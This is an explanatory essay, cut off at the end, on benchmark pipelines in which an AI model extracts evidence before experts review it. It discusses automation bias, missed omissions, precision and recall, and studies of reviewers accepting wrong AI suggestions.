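# When an AI model extracts the evidence before experts review it: automation bias and missed omissions in building benchmarks

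## How a model prepares sources for expert review

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare AI systems. To score the systems' work, its builders need an answer key (also called gold labels or ground truth), which contains the labels, facts or scoring criteria that count as correct. A calculator can supply the key for arithmetic, but for contract law or Kiswahili grammar the builders have to get it from documents and people who know the subject.

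Many benchmark builders now have a capable AI model read the source documents first, instead of having experts read them and write the answer key themselves. The model sorts the documents, pulls out what looks relevant and writes a list of findings or a batch of draft questions, which experts then check. The model is the *extractor*, and the person who accepts, edits, rejects or adds to its output is the *reviewer*. *Pre-annotation* means labels or extracts that a machine supplies before a person annotates the same material.

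Reviewers start from the list of evidence that the model extracted. They can catch an error on the list, but nothing on it shows that the model missed a finding. People who work with machine output are also prone to automation bias, the habit of relying on that output instead of checking for themselves.

Models now supply much of the material in benchmarks. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026) mapped 14,767 papers that introduced or updated a benchmark. The share with test material from a generative model rose from 15.6% in 2022 to 49.5% in 2024 and has stayed near half since. These figures are only a rough guide here because they count any test content that a model wrote, whether or not it came from source documents, and because a model also assigned the labels used to calculate them.

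### Why builders put the model first

Benchmark builders have a model prepare sources for expert review mostly because experts are expensive. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of long professional writing tasks, reports that a proficient legal practitioner needs more than ten hours to summarise one complex case. Experts also took more than ten hours to write the rubric for that task, the list of criteria for scoring a summary. Yifei, Chang and colleagues (2025) wanted research questions from 75 academic fields for *ResearchQA*, and say that a lack of affordable experts had kept earlier benchmarks narrow.

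People take about 89 seconds to decide whether a paper belongs in a literature review, according to earlier work cited in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026). *SciLitBench* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) is a benchmark built from a real literature review that began with 42,981 records. At that rate, one person would need roughly 1,060 hours, or half a working year, to screen them all before extracting anything from a full paper.

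Models have also become good enough at parts of the job to make the trade attractive. Zabaleta and Lin found a combination of models, voting together, that caught every relevant abstract in a hand-labelled set of 1,800 and spared people about 90% of the screening. (They chose that combination because it missed nothing on those 1,800, so it may do a little worse elsewhere.)

Some benchmark builders still pay experts to write the criteria. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 dialogues in HealthBench, a medical benchmark. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals in law and finance produced 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. Chen and colleagues class PRBench's criteria as written without help from a language model. That seems fair, because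 the criteria began with a professional asking what a good answer to a client's question would need, although an automated check did enforce design rules, such as one point per criterion.

An answer key written by experts can still be incomplete. In PRBench, a second expert reviewed and edited each task, and independent experts later marked every criterion "agree" or "disagree". They agreed with 93.9% of the criteria, but that figure does not measure what the list omits. Any omissions came from the experts themselves, though, because no machine-generated list influenced what they wrote.

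### From documents to draft questions

In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026) had a model extract the evidence before experts reviewed it, and they published the prompts for each stage. Their benchmark tests whether language models know the facts about a language that are needed to teach young children to read. One Kiswahili question asks how many consonant sounds the letters *d* and *h* stand for in the word *fedha*, and the answer is one. The benchmark has two versions so far, for Kiswahili as taught in Kenya and for English as taught in the United Kingdom.

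The process starts with gathering sources. Here the team picked the documents itself, eleven for Kiswahili and seven for English. The Kiswahili documents included pupils' books, teachers' guides, curriculum designs and two reference grammars. Larger projects use a search instead. For *ResearchQA*, a keyword search over titles returned 615,000 candidate survey articles, of which the builders could download 134,000 in full. The experts who later judged that benchmark did not see the other 481,000, or any surveys whose titles lacked the search keywords.

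The next step is to discard documents. There is little reason to discard any when there are only eleven, and the extractor in the Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark was instructed to read them all. But most of the labour saved on a set of tens of thousands comes from discarding. Zabaleta and Lin labelled 2,000 records by hand, then ran their voting models over the remaining 40,981. People read the 4,165 records that the models kept. The other 36,816 were recorded in the benchmark as exclusions based on the models' votes alone.

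To check the discarded records, the two researchers read a random 500 of them and found 2 that should have passed this first screening of titles and abstracts. At that error rate of 0.4%, around 147 records in the whole discard pile should have passed, compared with the 1,819 that did. An estimate based on two records is very imprecise, but it shows how a tiny error rate in a large discard pile can mean losing a noticeable share of the records that should have passed.

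Classifying sources can also affect which facts reach reviewers. In the Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark, the extractor assigns each document a tier (curriculum, teacher material, pupil material, other) and files each fact under one of nine linguistic domains and a school grade. Reviewers see the domain and grade on every question they receive and can correct both. But the prompt for writing questions instructs the model to skip any fact whose domain looks wrong or that has no bearing on children's literacy. If the model skips a fact by mistake, it writes no question about it, so reviewers can't correct the error.

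A model can also shape the categories. For *SciLitBench*, Llama 3.3-70B drafted extraction reports across the collection and proposed which categories to merge or split. Researchers chose the final scheme, and Zabaleta and Lin acknowledge that it reflects the process used to create it.

The extractor in the Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark takes one document at a time and lists "testable facts", each with a verbatim example and its location by file, page and heading. The prompt forbids it to use its own knowledge of the language and requires it to write "absent" wherever a document has nothing on a given domain and grade. These rules should keep out invented facts, but they do less to prevent omissions. An entry of "absent" looks the same whether the document has no relevant evidence or the extractor missed it, and a reviewer can tell which only by opening the document.

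How much an extractor overlooks depends heavily on what it is looking for. Zabaleta and Lin tested 22 models on 888 papers. The best model identified the year of publication with 97% accuracy, but no model recovered more than 30% of the reported results that human annotators had marked, or more than 25% of the stated limitations. Some of the same models were highly accurate in what they did list, with up to 92% of their extracted results correct, but they achieved this by listing little. A short, clean, plausible list can therefore come from a model that missed most of the evidence. All 22 were open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download), and many were well behind the best of late 2026, so the best current models probably recover more.

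Several textbooks will state the same rule, so a model then merges the duplicates into one entry that lists every source document. In the Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark, the model works only from the extractor's lists, not the documents, so it cannot recover a fact that extraction missed. If it mistakes two different facts for duplicates, it merges them. When documents disagree about the grade at which children meet a rule, the model uses the grade from the highest-tier document and notes the conflict in the entry's description. The record for a finished question has fields for the grade, the sources and the kind of evidence behind the grade, but not for that description.

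To draft questions, the model goes back to the documents. It receives the merged list of facts with a batch of sources, writes up to two candidate questions per fact, and checks the wording against the source. It may write only about facts on the list. This step produced 307 candidates for Kiswahili and 377 for English. Another pass then checks the candidates against fifteen rules of good question design, such as not giving away the answer. This pass uses only the text of the questions, and its prompt excludes judging whether a question is faithful to its source.

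A selection program made the last cut before reviewers saw any questions. Ten models answered every question, and the program removed the 85 Kiswahili and 217 English questions that all ten got right. It then narrowed the rest based on difficulty, how well each question separated strong models from weak ones, and balance across domains and grades. This left 150 Kiswahili and 140 English questions. The process removed every Kiswahili question at pre-primary level.

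Losses of this last kind are deliberate, and the team reports how many there were. *ResearchQA* makes a similar cut by having a model rank the candidate scoring criteria for each question and keeping the top eight. The 31 annotators with doctoral-level training judged only criteria that had passed this ranking, and they found that 87% of these deserved at least a sentence in a good answer.

### What the reviewers of the Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark did

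Reviewers read every question that survived selection. They used a fixed form to judge whether each question was sound, with the options accept, edit or reject, and whether its labels were right.

| | Candidates written | Sent to review | After first reviewer | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiswahili | 307 | 150 | 138 | 135 |
| English | 377 | 140 | 137 | 137 |

For Kiswahili, a pedagogy expert dropped 12 questions and corrected 9. A native speaker who specializes in early literacy then dropped 3 more and edited 10. For English, one reviewer dropped 3 questions and rewrote 7. Most of the 12 Kiswahili questions that the pedagogy expert dropped tested the same feature as another question. Others gave away their answer, had more than one defensible answer, or tested expertise that a teacher would not need.

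This review improved the benchmark, but none of the three options adds a question, so the totals only fall. Lelièvre and colleagues do not report anyone asking whether the 150 questions left out something that a Kiswahili teacher would consider basic.

Each question includes the location of its source, so a reviewer could have checked the original page, but the team does not report whether any did. It also does not estimate how many testable facts in the documents the extractor failed to list. A reviewer fluent in Kiswahili can judge most of these questions from memory, which may well be enough to tell whether an answer is right. Judging answers is a different task from reading a teachers' guide to find facts that no question covers.

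The reviewers did catch one kind of omission, which was valid answers that the drafting stage had left off a question's list of accepted answers. The second Kiswahili reviewer's edits mainly added these. The team found the same fault during development, when many models kept giving a correct synonym that the key did not contain. The reviewer could see each question with its answers beneath it, and the team could see a run of odd wrong marks, but there is no similar sign of an omission when a fact never became a question.

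### Two meanings of "stronger model"

Builders may describe their extractor as a stronger model, which can mean more capable than the other models in the pipeline or more capable than the models being tested. In *ExpertLongBench*, GPT-4o was stronger only in the first sense. Ruan and colleagues used it to turn expert-written reference texts into checklists. For the outputs of the tested systems, they switched to a cheaper model, Qwen2.5-72B, and measured its extraction against GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was also one of the eleven models the benchmark tested, so it could not be more capable than all of them.

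An extractor does not have to be stronger in either sense. Yifei and colleagues used one small model, gpt-4.1-mini, to filter the survey articles, write 21,000 questions and draft 160,000 scoring criteria. They used those criteria to grade 18 systems, including commercial research agents that search the web and write long reports. The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark team does not name the model that surveyed the documents, so readers cannot tell whether it was stronger.

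An extractor that is stronger than the models being tested may be better at writing questions they find hard. The share of the documents' findings that it extracted still has to be measured separately.

### Precision and recall

Two ratios describe the quality of an extractor's list. Precision is the share of the listed items that are correct. Recall is the share of all the items that should be on the list that are in fact on it. If $TP$ is the number of correct items listed, $FP$ the number of wrong items listed and $FN$ the number of correct items missing, then

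$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}.$$

In an invented example, a team wants an answer key of findings from 200 documents, which contain 500 true findings in total. The extractor reads all the documents and lists 450 items. Of these, 420 are true findings and 30 are errors, such as misread numbers or claims that a document mentions only to reject. Precision is 420/450, or 93%. Recall is 420/500, or 84%, because the extractor missed 80 true findings.

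The team can calculate precision by checking the 450 items on the list, because both numbers in that fraction come from the list. Recall also requires the total of 500, which is known here only because the example is made up. In a real project nobody has that number at the outset, and it can't be worked out from the list. A reviewer can find the 30 wrong items by going through the 450 rows, each with its source beside it, but somebody has to go back to the 200 documents to find the 80 missing ones.

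## Automation bias and justified reliance

In the invented example of 200 documents, the extractor's list had 30 wrong rows and was missing 80 true findings. A reviewer who lets some of those errors through may have relied too much on the model, read every page and made an ordinary mistake, or sensibly trusted a model that is usually right. These explanations call for different remedies, so the terms for them should be narrow.

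### What counts as automation bias

Psychologists developed the idea of automation bias by studying aircraft cockpits. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly scenarios in which they could make errors with their automated aids. The researchers use the term for errors that come from treating automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that the pilot takes the machine's signal as a shortcut and stops looking for other information.

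The definition covers two kinds of error. A *commission error* is accepting or acting on something wrong that the machine proposed, such as one of the 30 wrong rows. An *omission error* is failing to notice something because the machine did not point it out, such as one of the 80 missing findings.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka tested 80 students on a flight simulator. They had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do, but it stayed silent on six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate. Those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events and followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Those without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six unannounced events.

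Participants without the aid noticed nearly all the events that aided participants missed, which ties the misses to automation and shows that the events were not simply hard to see. The same test applies to annotation. If experts working from the documents alone would also overlook a finding buried in an appendix, a reviewer who overlooks it has not made an omission error in this sense. A raw count of reviewers' mistakes therefore overstates automation bias unless it is compared with the number they would have made unaided.

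Many people now use the term "automation bias" more loosely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. This definition is adequate for most purposes, but it leaves open how much reliance is too much.

### Anchoring, complacency and confirmation bias

Three other habits can produce the same wrong entry in an answer key.

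Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first value one sees, whatever its source. Suppose a reviewer has to score from 0 to 100 how strongly a paper supports a claim, and the form already shows the extractor's score of 70. The reviewer settles on 65, while colleagues who start with an empty box choose about 45. To test whether anchoring explains the difference, the team could show the same 70 to other reviewers and tell them it is a random number. Scores near 65 would mean that it does, while scores near 45 would mean that the first reviewer was relying on the extractor.

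*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) reports something close to anchoring among people shown two candidate answers from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. They favored the first answer and discounted the second, even when the second was right. Both answers came from the same model, so trust in the model can't fully explain the preference, though people may have assumed that it listed the better answer first.

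Complacency is reduced monitoring. A reviewer who checks 200 rows against their sources, finds them all correct, and stops opening the sources is complacent, even if the other 250 rows turn out to be correct. A reviewer who opens every source can still make a commission error, for example by seeing that a table gives 12.4% where the row has 14.2% and keeping 14.2% on the assumption that there was a reason for the model's figure. Skitka ran further studies on whether people fail to look for contrary information or see it and discount it.

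Automation bias and complacency often occur together. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, reports that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not cure it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) adds that clinicians are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, they have several things to do and their shift is nearly over. Much the same probably applies to an expert at row 400 of a 450-row review.

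Confirmation bias is giving too much weight to evidence that fits what one already believes. For example, a reviewer convinced that a drug works might see two wrong findings from the extractor, one that the drug lowered mortality and one that it had no effect. This reviewer would accept the first without checking it but check the source and reject the second, whereas a reviewer with automation bias would accept both.

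Confirmation bias can also affect which advice people follow. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) describes earlier work by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in which participants showed no general automation bias but were more likely to follow an algorithm's negative feedback about a person from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Reviewers who accept a modest share of suggestions on average can therefore still rely heavily on the ones they already agreed with.

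### The case for deferring to the model

Relying on a machine that makes mistakes can still be better than working without it. Skitka's students scored 88.67 out of 100 with the flawed aid and 83.68 without it. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, the aided group got about 11 more right than the unaided group. This outweighed the roughly two extra events they missed and the four wrong instructions they followed. They could have scored higher still by checking the gauges.

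Some researchers would not call this good reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition on which people rely appropriately when they can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. Under that definition, someone who accepts everything from an accurate system is only complying with it, however good the results. This makes sense for judging people, but a benchmark builder mostly wants an answer key with few errors, and accepting everything might be the best available way to get one.

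The argument for doing so goes like this:

1. The model errs less often than the reviewer.
2. The reviewer cannot tell which cases are the exceptions, where the model is wrong and the reviewer would be right.
3. So when the reviewer overrides the model, the change is more likely to spoil a right answer than to fix a wrong one.
4. The reviewer should therefore accept what the model produces.

The first premise compares the model with the reviewer, so calling the extractor a "stronger model" does not establish it. A model can be more capable than the models a benchmark will test and still know less about Kiswahili than a Kiswahili teacher.

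Still, the AI is often more accurate than the people judging the same material. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind model and crowd workers judged whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were factually accurate. The model was right on 87.7%, individual workers on 75.1% and a majority vote of workers on 80.6%. Xu and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini and lay raters on questions about specialist knowledge, long documents and deception. GPT-5-mini scored 68.9%, and a majority vote of the raters scored 49.9%. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people working alone did worse than the AI assistant at checking every legal requirement for a default judgment (a ruling against a defendant who never responded).

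The crowd workers in the first two comparisons were not domain experts, and Xu and colleagues warn that results could differ with experts. But GPT-5-mini is well behind the best models of late 2026. Reviewers also improve; in a later round, Jain and colleagues' more practiced workers reached 82.7% individually.

A model can also be better than the reviewer at one part of the job and worse at another. Some extractors that Zabaleta and Lin tested list few findings but get most of them right. For an extractor like that, the first premise may hold for the findings it lists but fail badly for those it omits.

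An earlier version of the second premise appears in Bainbridge (1983), *Ironies of Automation*, which discusses operators who supervise automated industrial plants. Engineers install the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. Bainbridge asked how people whose judgment wasn't good enough to make the decisions could choose which of the computer's decisions to accept, and concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task".

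I think this is too pessimistic for much of annotation.

Bainbridge's operators had to judge a computer's decisions in real time, whereas a reviewer has the row, the page it came from, and as much time as the budget allows. Anyone who checks the page can see a misread number, even if the model is much better at reading 200 documents. The objection is stronger for judgment calls, such as whether a limitation is important enough to list, because a reviewer can't settle those by checking the page.

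Experiments have had mixed results in identifying the cases where a human should overrule the model. In Xu and colleagues' data, the model was wrong and the human majority right on 8.9% of items. Overruling the model on exactly those items would have raised accuracy from 68.9% to nearly 78%. The team's best rule for choosing between the model and the majority, based on how confident each was, reached 69.3%, and the experiment was too small to establish even that gain. On the questions about deception, the model's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

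Jain and colleagues got better results. They ran their model 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the model was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Giving people those sentences and leaving the rest to the model raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. Low agreement between runs identified a group of sentences on which people did better, so the workers did not have to recognize the exceptions themselves.

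Research on clinical prediction supports the third step, that overriding adds error. Dawes, Faust and Meehl, as quoted on the website CogSci Summaries, found that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'". Some exceptions are justified. In the classic example, a formula predicts whether somebody will go to the cinema, and it makes sense to overrule it on learning that the person has a broken leg. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, teams also erred more by relying on the AI too little than by relying on it too much. They passed up 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct AI answer, and dropped a correct answer of their own for a wrong AI one 1.7% of the time.

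The people reviewing default judgments are a counterexample. They did worse than the assistant when working unaided, so the first premise was true of them. But with its help they caught most of its mistakes, and on most requirements they did at least as well as the assistant alone, so the conclusion did not hold. A reviewer who would produce a worse list alone can still improve the model's list if most of the reviewer's changes are right.

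### When review lowers the error rate

Whether review helps depends on three rates. Let $e$ be the share of listed items that the model got wrong, $c$ the share of those errors that the reviewer fixes, and $o$ the overcorrection rate, which is the share of correct items that the reviewer wrongly changes or rejects.

After review, two groups of items are wrong. The model's uncaught errors make up $e(1-c)$ of the list, and the correct items that the reviewer spoiled make up $(1-e)o$. The error rate after review is therefore

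$$e' = e(1-c) + (1-e)o.$$

Review helps only if $e'$ is smaller than $e$. Subtracting $e$ from both sides and rearranging gives

$$e \cdot c > (1-e) \cdot o,$$

which means that the reviewer must fix more items than they spoil. Take a reviewer who catches 60% of errors and spoils 3% of correct items:

| Wrong before review | Errors left in | Errors added | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.0% | 2.7% | 6.7% |
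| 5% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 0.8% | 2.9% | 3.7% |

The same person, working equally well, removes a third of the errors from the first list and nearly doubles the errors in the last. The review breaks even when the extractor's error rate is $e = o/(c+o)$, here about 4.8%. As extractors improve, a review that used to help can start adding more errors than it removes, even if the reviewer gets no worse.

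A high catch rate alone does not show that reliance is justified, because a reviewer who rejects every row catches all the errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which covers tests of how well people work with AI, therefore recommends measuring both whether people catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also reports both, counting undetected errors as over-reliance and unnecessary corrections as under-reliance.

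These rates don't show why a reviewer accepted a row. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when a person's first answer already matched the machine's. Reviewers who start from the extractor's list usually record no first answer, so an accepted row could reflect careful checking, prior knowledge or automatic acceptance.

The formula can be applied to Jain and colleagues' results. In one experiment, workers judged the 280 low-confidence sentences using the model's search results and quoted evidence, but without seeing its verdict. They were right on 64.0% of the sentences that the model had wrong and on 79.3% of those it had right. They weren't overriding a verdict, but their answers can stand in for a review with $c$ = 64.0% and $o$ = 20.7%. The model's error rate on these sentences was 39.5%. The formula gives an error rate of 26.7% after review,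 which matches the reported accuracy of 73.3%.

With those rates, the break-even point is about 24%. The model was wrong on 12.3% of the full set, so workers who behaved the same way there would have made the ratings worse. But they would probably spoil fewer ratings on the easy sentences, which is a reason to measure $o$ on the kind of material reviewers will see.

A builder who knows none of the three rates can still find out whether a review helped. Checking a random sample of the changed items against their sources gives an estimate of the share of changes that were fixes. If each change either fixes a wrong item or spoils a right one, review lowers the error rate exactly when that share is more than half. In the table, fixes make up 69% of the changes when the starting error rate is 10% and 29% when it is 2%.

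### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only items on the list. Suppose the same reviewer, with $c$ = 60% and $o$ = 3%, reviews the 450 rows of the invented example. The reviewer removes 18 of the 30 wrong rows and wrongly deletes about 13 of the 420 correct ones. Precision rises from 93% to 97%, but recall falls from 84% to about 81%, because the wrongly deleted findings add to the 80 that were already missing.

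It also treats $c$ and $o$ as fixed, but they probably change with $e$. The errors that remain in a better model's output may be harder to spot, and a reviewer who has seen hundreds of correct rows may stop checking, so $c$ could fall as the extractor improves. Greater trust could lower $o$ as well. A team that measured $c$ and $o$ with last year's extractor should not assume that the values still hold.

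Some errors also do more harm than others. Challen and colleagues describe dermatologists who over-diagnose malignant skin lesions, which lowers their apparent accuracy but is safer than missing a cancer. In a benchmark, deleting one good question from several hundred may do little harm, while a wrong answer left in the key means that every system that answers correctly is marked wrong. If an uncaught error does $k$ times as much harm as a spoiled item, review is worthwhile when $k \cdot e \cdot c > (1-e) \cdot o$. At $e$ = 2% in the table, that happens once $k$ exceeds about 2.5. A reviewer who mostly deletes doubtful questions may therefore be worth having even when the unweighted error rate goes up.

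The last omission matters most for the argument about deference. A benchmark is supposed to compare models with a standard that doesn't depend on them. If builders accept whatever the extractor produces, a high score partly measures agreement with the extractor. Tested systems then gain marks for sharing its mistakes and lose marks for avoiding them. If all the errors come from one model, an error rate of 2% could distort a comparison more than a somewhat higher rate of scattered human errors.

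Even the claim that the model errs less often than the reviewer has to be checked against an outside standard. Jain and colleagues could show that their model beat the crowd workers only because they had labels from other, high-quality human raters to score both against. A benchmark builder who wants to justify deferring to an extractor needs at least a sample of such labels, from people who did not see the extractor's output.

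## Why experts accept wrong suggestions

An extractor's wrong rows enter an answer key only if reviewers accept them. Statistical agencies faced the same problem long before language models. When a survey asks people what they do for a living, a coder assigns each written answer a number from a standard occupation list, and a second coder who can see that number may then check it. Survey researchers call this *dependent verification*. In 2012, Lyberg and colleagues set out four principles to explain why the second coder accepts wrong codes. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, apply the same principles to people who review AI suggestions.

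### Four principles from survey coding

Accepting a row takes one click, while rejecting it may mean searching a report for the right figure and typing it in, so a tired reviewer has a reason to find the row acceptable. People also defer more to an algorithm as its output becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

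Experts also use shortcuts, such as checking less carefully after a run of correct rows, or accepting a finding because a quotation appears next to it, without asking whether the quotation supports it.

People are more willing to accept a suggestion from a source they like, know or think competent, and these feelings can override their reasoning. Experts may therefore accept a language model's suggestions more readily simply because it explains them well. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarizes clinical research in which almost every kind of explanation changed how much weight clinicians gave to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell right advice from wrong.

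People also expect a system to be logical. If a row gives a company's 2019 emissions as its 2020 figure, a reviewer who notices the mismatch might assume the extractor was following some convention, such as a reporting year that ends in spring, and leave the figure alone. Beck and colleagues did not test this principle because they had no way to observe what reviewers assumed about the system.

An expert may change their mind for several of these reasons at once, and sometimes for none of them. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, and could revise their ratings after seeing an AI's output. Their reasons for revising split fairly evenly between having overlooked a finding that the AI flagged, trusting the AI more than their own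 first judgment, and other or unclear reasons. A resident who goes back to the image and sees a missed finding is using the AI well. When residents changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

### An experiment with planted errors

Beck and colleagues tested the other three principles on 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports. A sentence above each table gave the company's greenhouse gas emissions for a certain year and scope "according to the AI", and the worker had to say whether the figure was right. Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, scope 2 covers emissions from the electricity it buys, and scope 3 covers other emissions along its supply chain.

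The researchers wrote the suggestions without using AI so that they could plant errors. They modeled these errors on ones that language models had made in the same kind of work. They already had the right answers from an earlier project in which experts annotated the tables.

They varied three things at random:

- Some workers had to enter the right figure whenever they called a suggestion wrong, while others only had to flag it.
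- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- Half the workers could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 in pay, by finishing among the most accurate 10%.

The team scored only the last seven tables, of which four had a wrong suggestion and three a right one.

Workers were much less likely to catch an error when they had to understand the annotation rules to see it. They caught 82% of slips such as a confused digit, and about 77% of errors where the figure came from the wrong cell of the table and so belonged to another year or scope. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules, even though the rules were in the tutorial and at the bottom of every screen. Misunderstanding also led workers to reject a correct suggestion. Only 21% accepted it, and it made sense only to someone who knew the two ways of calculating scope 2 emissions.

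We can't tell whether automation bias explains the 31%, because the experiment had no comparison group working without suggestions. The experts were most likely to miss errors that took subject knowledge to spot. Almost anyone can check whether two numbers match, so benchmark builders hire experts mainly to catch the errors that require such knowledge.

Workers made fewer corrections when they had to supply the right figure, as the principle about effort predicts. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones. Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared once the team controlled for the workers' characteristics and time spent. The paper's abstract includes the increase in accepted errors but omits the effect on accuracy.

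Saving effort may be only part of the explanation. A reviewer who has to enter a replacement must go back to the table to find one, and may then discover that the suggestion was right.

The requirement might even improve a typical extractor's list. In the review formula, it lowered both $c$, the share of errors that reviewers fix, and $o$, the share of correct items they spoil. With four wrong suggestions for every three right ones, accuracy can hold steady only if $o$ falls by a third more than $c$ does. On a list that is mostly right, the same two changes would raise accuracy, because many more rows are correct and would benefit from the lower $o$. This assumes that the rates would carry over, which is doubtful because the confusing scope 2 table probably inflated $o$ in this experiment.

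Early impressions mattered less than Beck and colleagues expected. Workers who had just seen three wrong suggestions handled the next seven tables much like workers who had seen three right ones. They may have judged each table afresh, or their existing opinions of AI may have been too firm for three examples to change. But an expert working through 450 rows has far longer to form an impression than these workers had.

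The bonus made no clear difference either. It was small, and nine in ten workers could not win it, so a larger bonus that more workers could win might have worked. Money also can't replace an understanding of the rules, and Beck and colleagues think many workers were already trying hard. Workers spent an average of 54 seconds on a wrong suggestion and 55 seconds on a right one, so there is no sign that the errors slowed them down.

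Workers' opinions of AI did predict how many errors they caught. A week before the task, 1,230 of them had answered six questions about AI and automation in what looked like an unrelated survey. The more skeptical half let fewer errors through and were more accurate overall. Skepticism was still linked to accuracy after the team controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Workers who had not taken the survey performed like the half who favored AI. Beck and colleagues note that AI researchers probably favor AI too, so they may miss errors when they review its output.

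A builder should hesitate before recruiting skeptics because of this result, though. Skeptics also rejected more right suggestions, and this counted little against them in the experiment because more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong. For example, a skeptic might catch 70% of errors but make 10% of correct items wrong, while a more trusting reviewer might catch 60% and make 5% wrong. With the experiment's mix of suggestions, the skeptic would leave fewer items wrong than the trusting reviewer (21% versus 25%). On the invented list of 450 rows with 30 errors, the skeptic would leave more wrong (11% versus 7%).

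### Whether expertise protects

The workers in Beck and colleagues' study were not specialists in emissions reporting, and the team warns that experts might behave differently. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) has a similar caveat that its crowd workers may be unusually open to a model's influence.

There is some evidence that experts are less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared studies of people analyzing data with AI help. Nine found automation bias and four did not. Of the nine, five used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, on tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two gave people with specialist knowledge a task outside their normal work. Three gave experts a task they really do, and found much weaker evidence of bias.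 (These add up to ten, so the counts are approximate.) All four studies that found no bias tested experts on their own kind of task.

Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the reported bias comes from participants who have no reason to check properly. That is plausible, but the studies also differed in other ways. Most of those that found bias asked people to make predictions, which are harder to check than statements about the present. Experts working in their own field also both know more and care more about the answer. Comparing studies can't separate these explanations.

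Wrong suggestions can badly sway even radiologists reading mammograms, who are experts at that task. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists gave BI-RADS ratings to 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

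| Experience of the radiologist | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The table doesn't show how the radiologists did unaided, so part of each gap may come from right suggestions improving the ratings. The radiologists also knew that their answers wouldn't affect any patient's treatment, which could have made them less careful than they are at work.

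In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, or bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans, once with an AI's marks and once without. On some scans, the AI marked aneurysms that weren't there. Inexperienced readers called 63.3% of those scans unremarkable without the AI, but only 23.3% with the false marks. Moderately experienced readers went from 60.0% to 46.7%, while very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. Each group made only 30 readings under each condition, so the result for the middle group could be chance, but the difference between inexperienced and very experienced readers is large.

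The most experienced readers resisted false marks better than the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study resisted wrong ratings. This may be partly because a mark on a scan gives the reader a specific place to check, which a suggested rating doesn't.

Several recent trials have given physicians wrong advice from a language model. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

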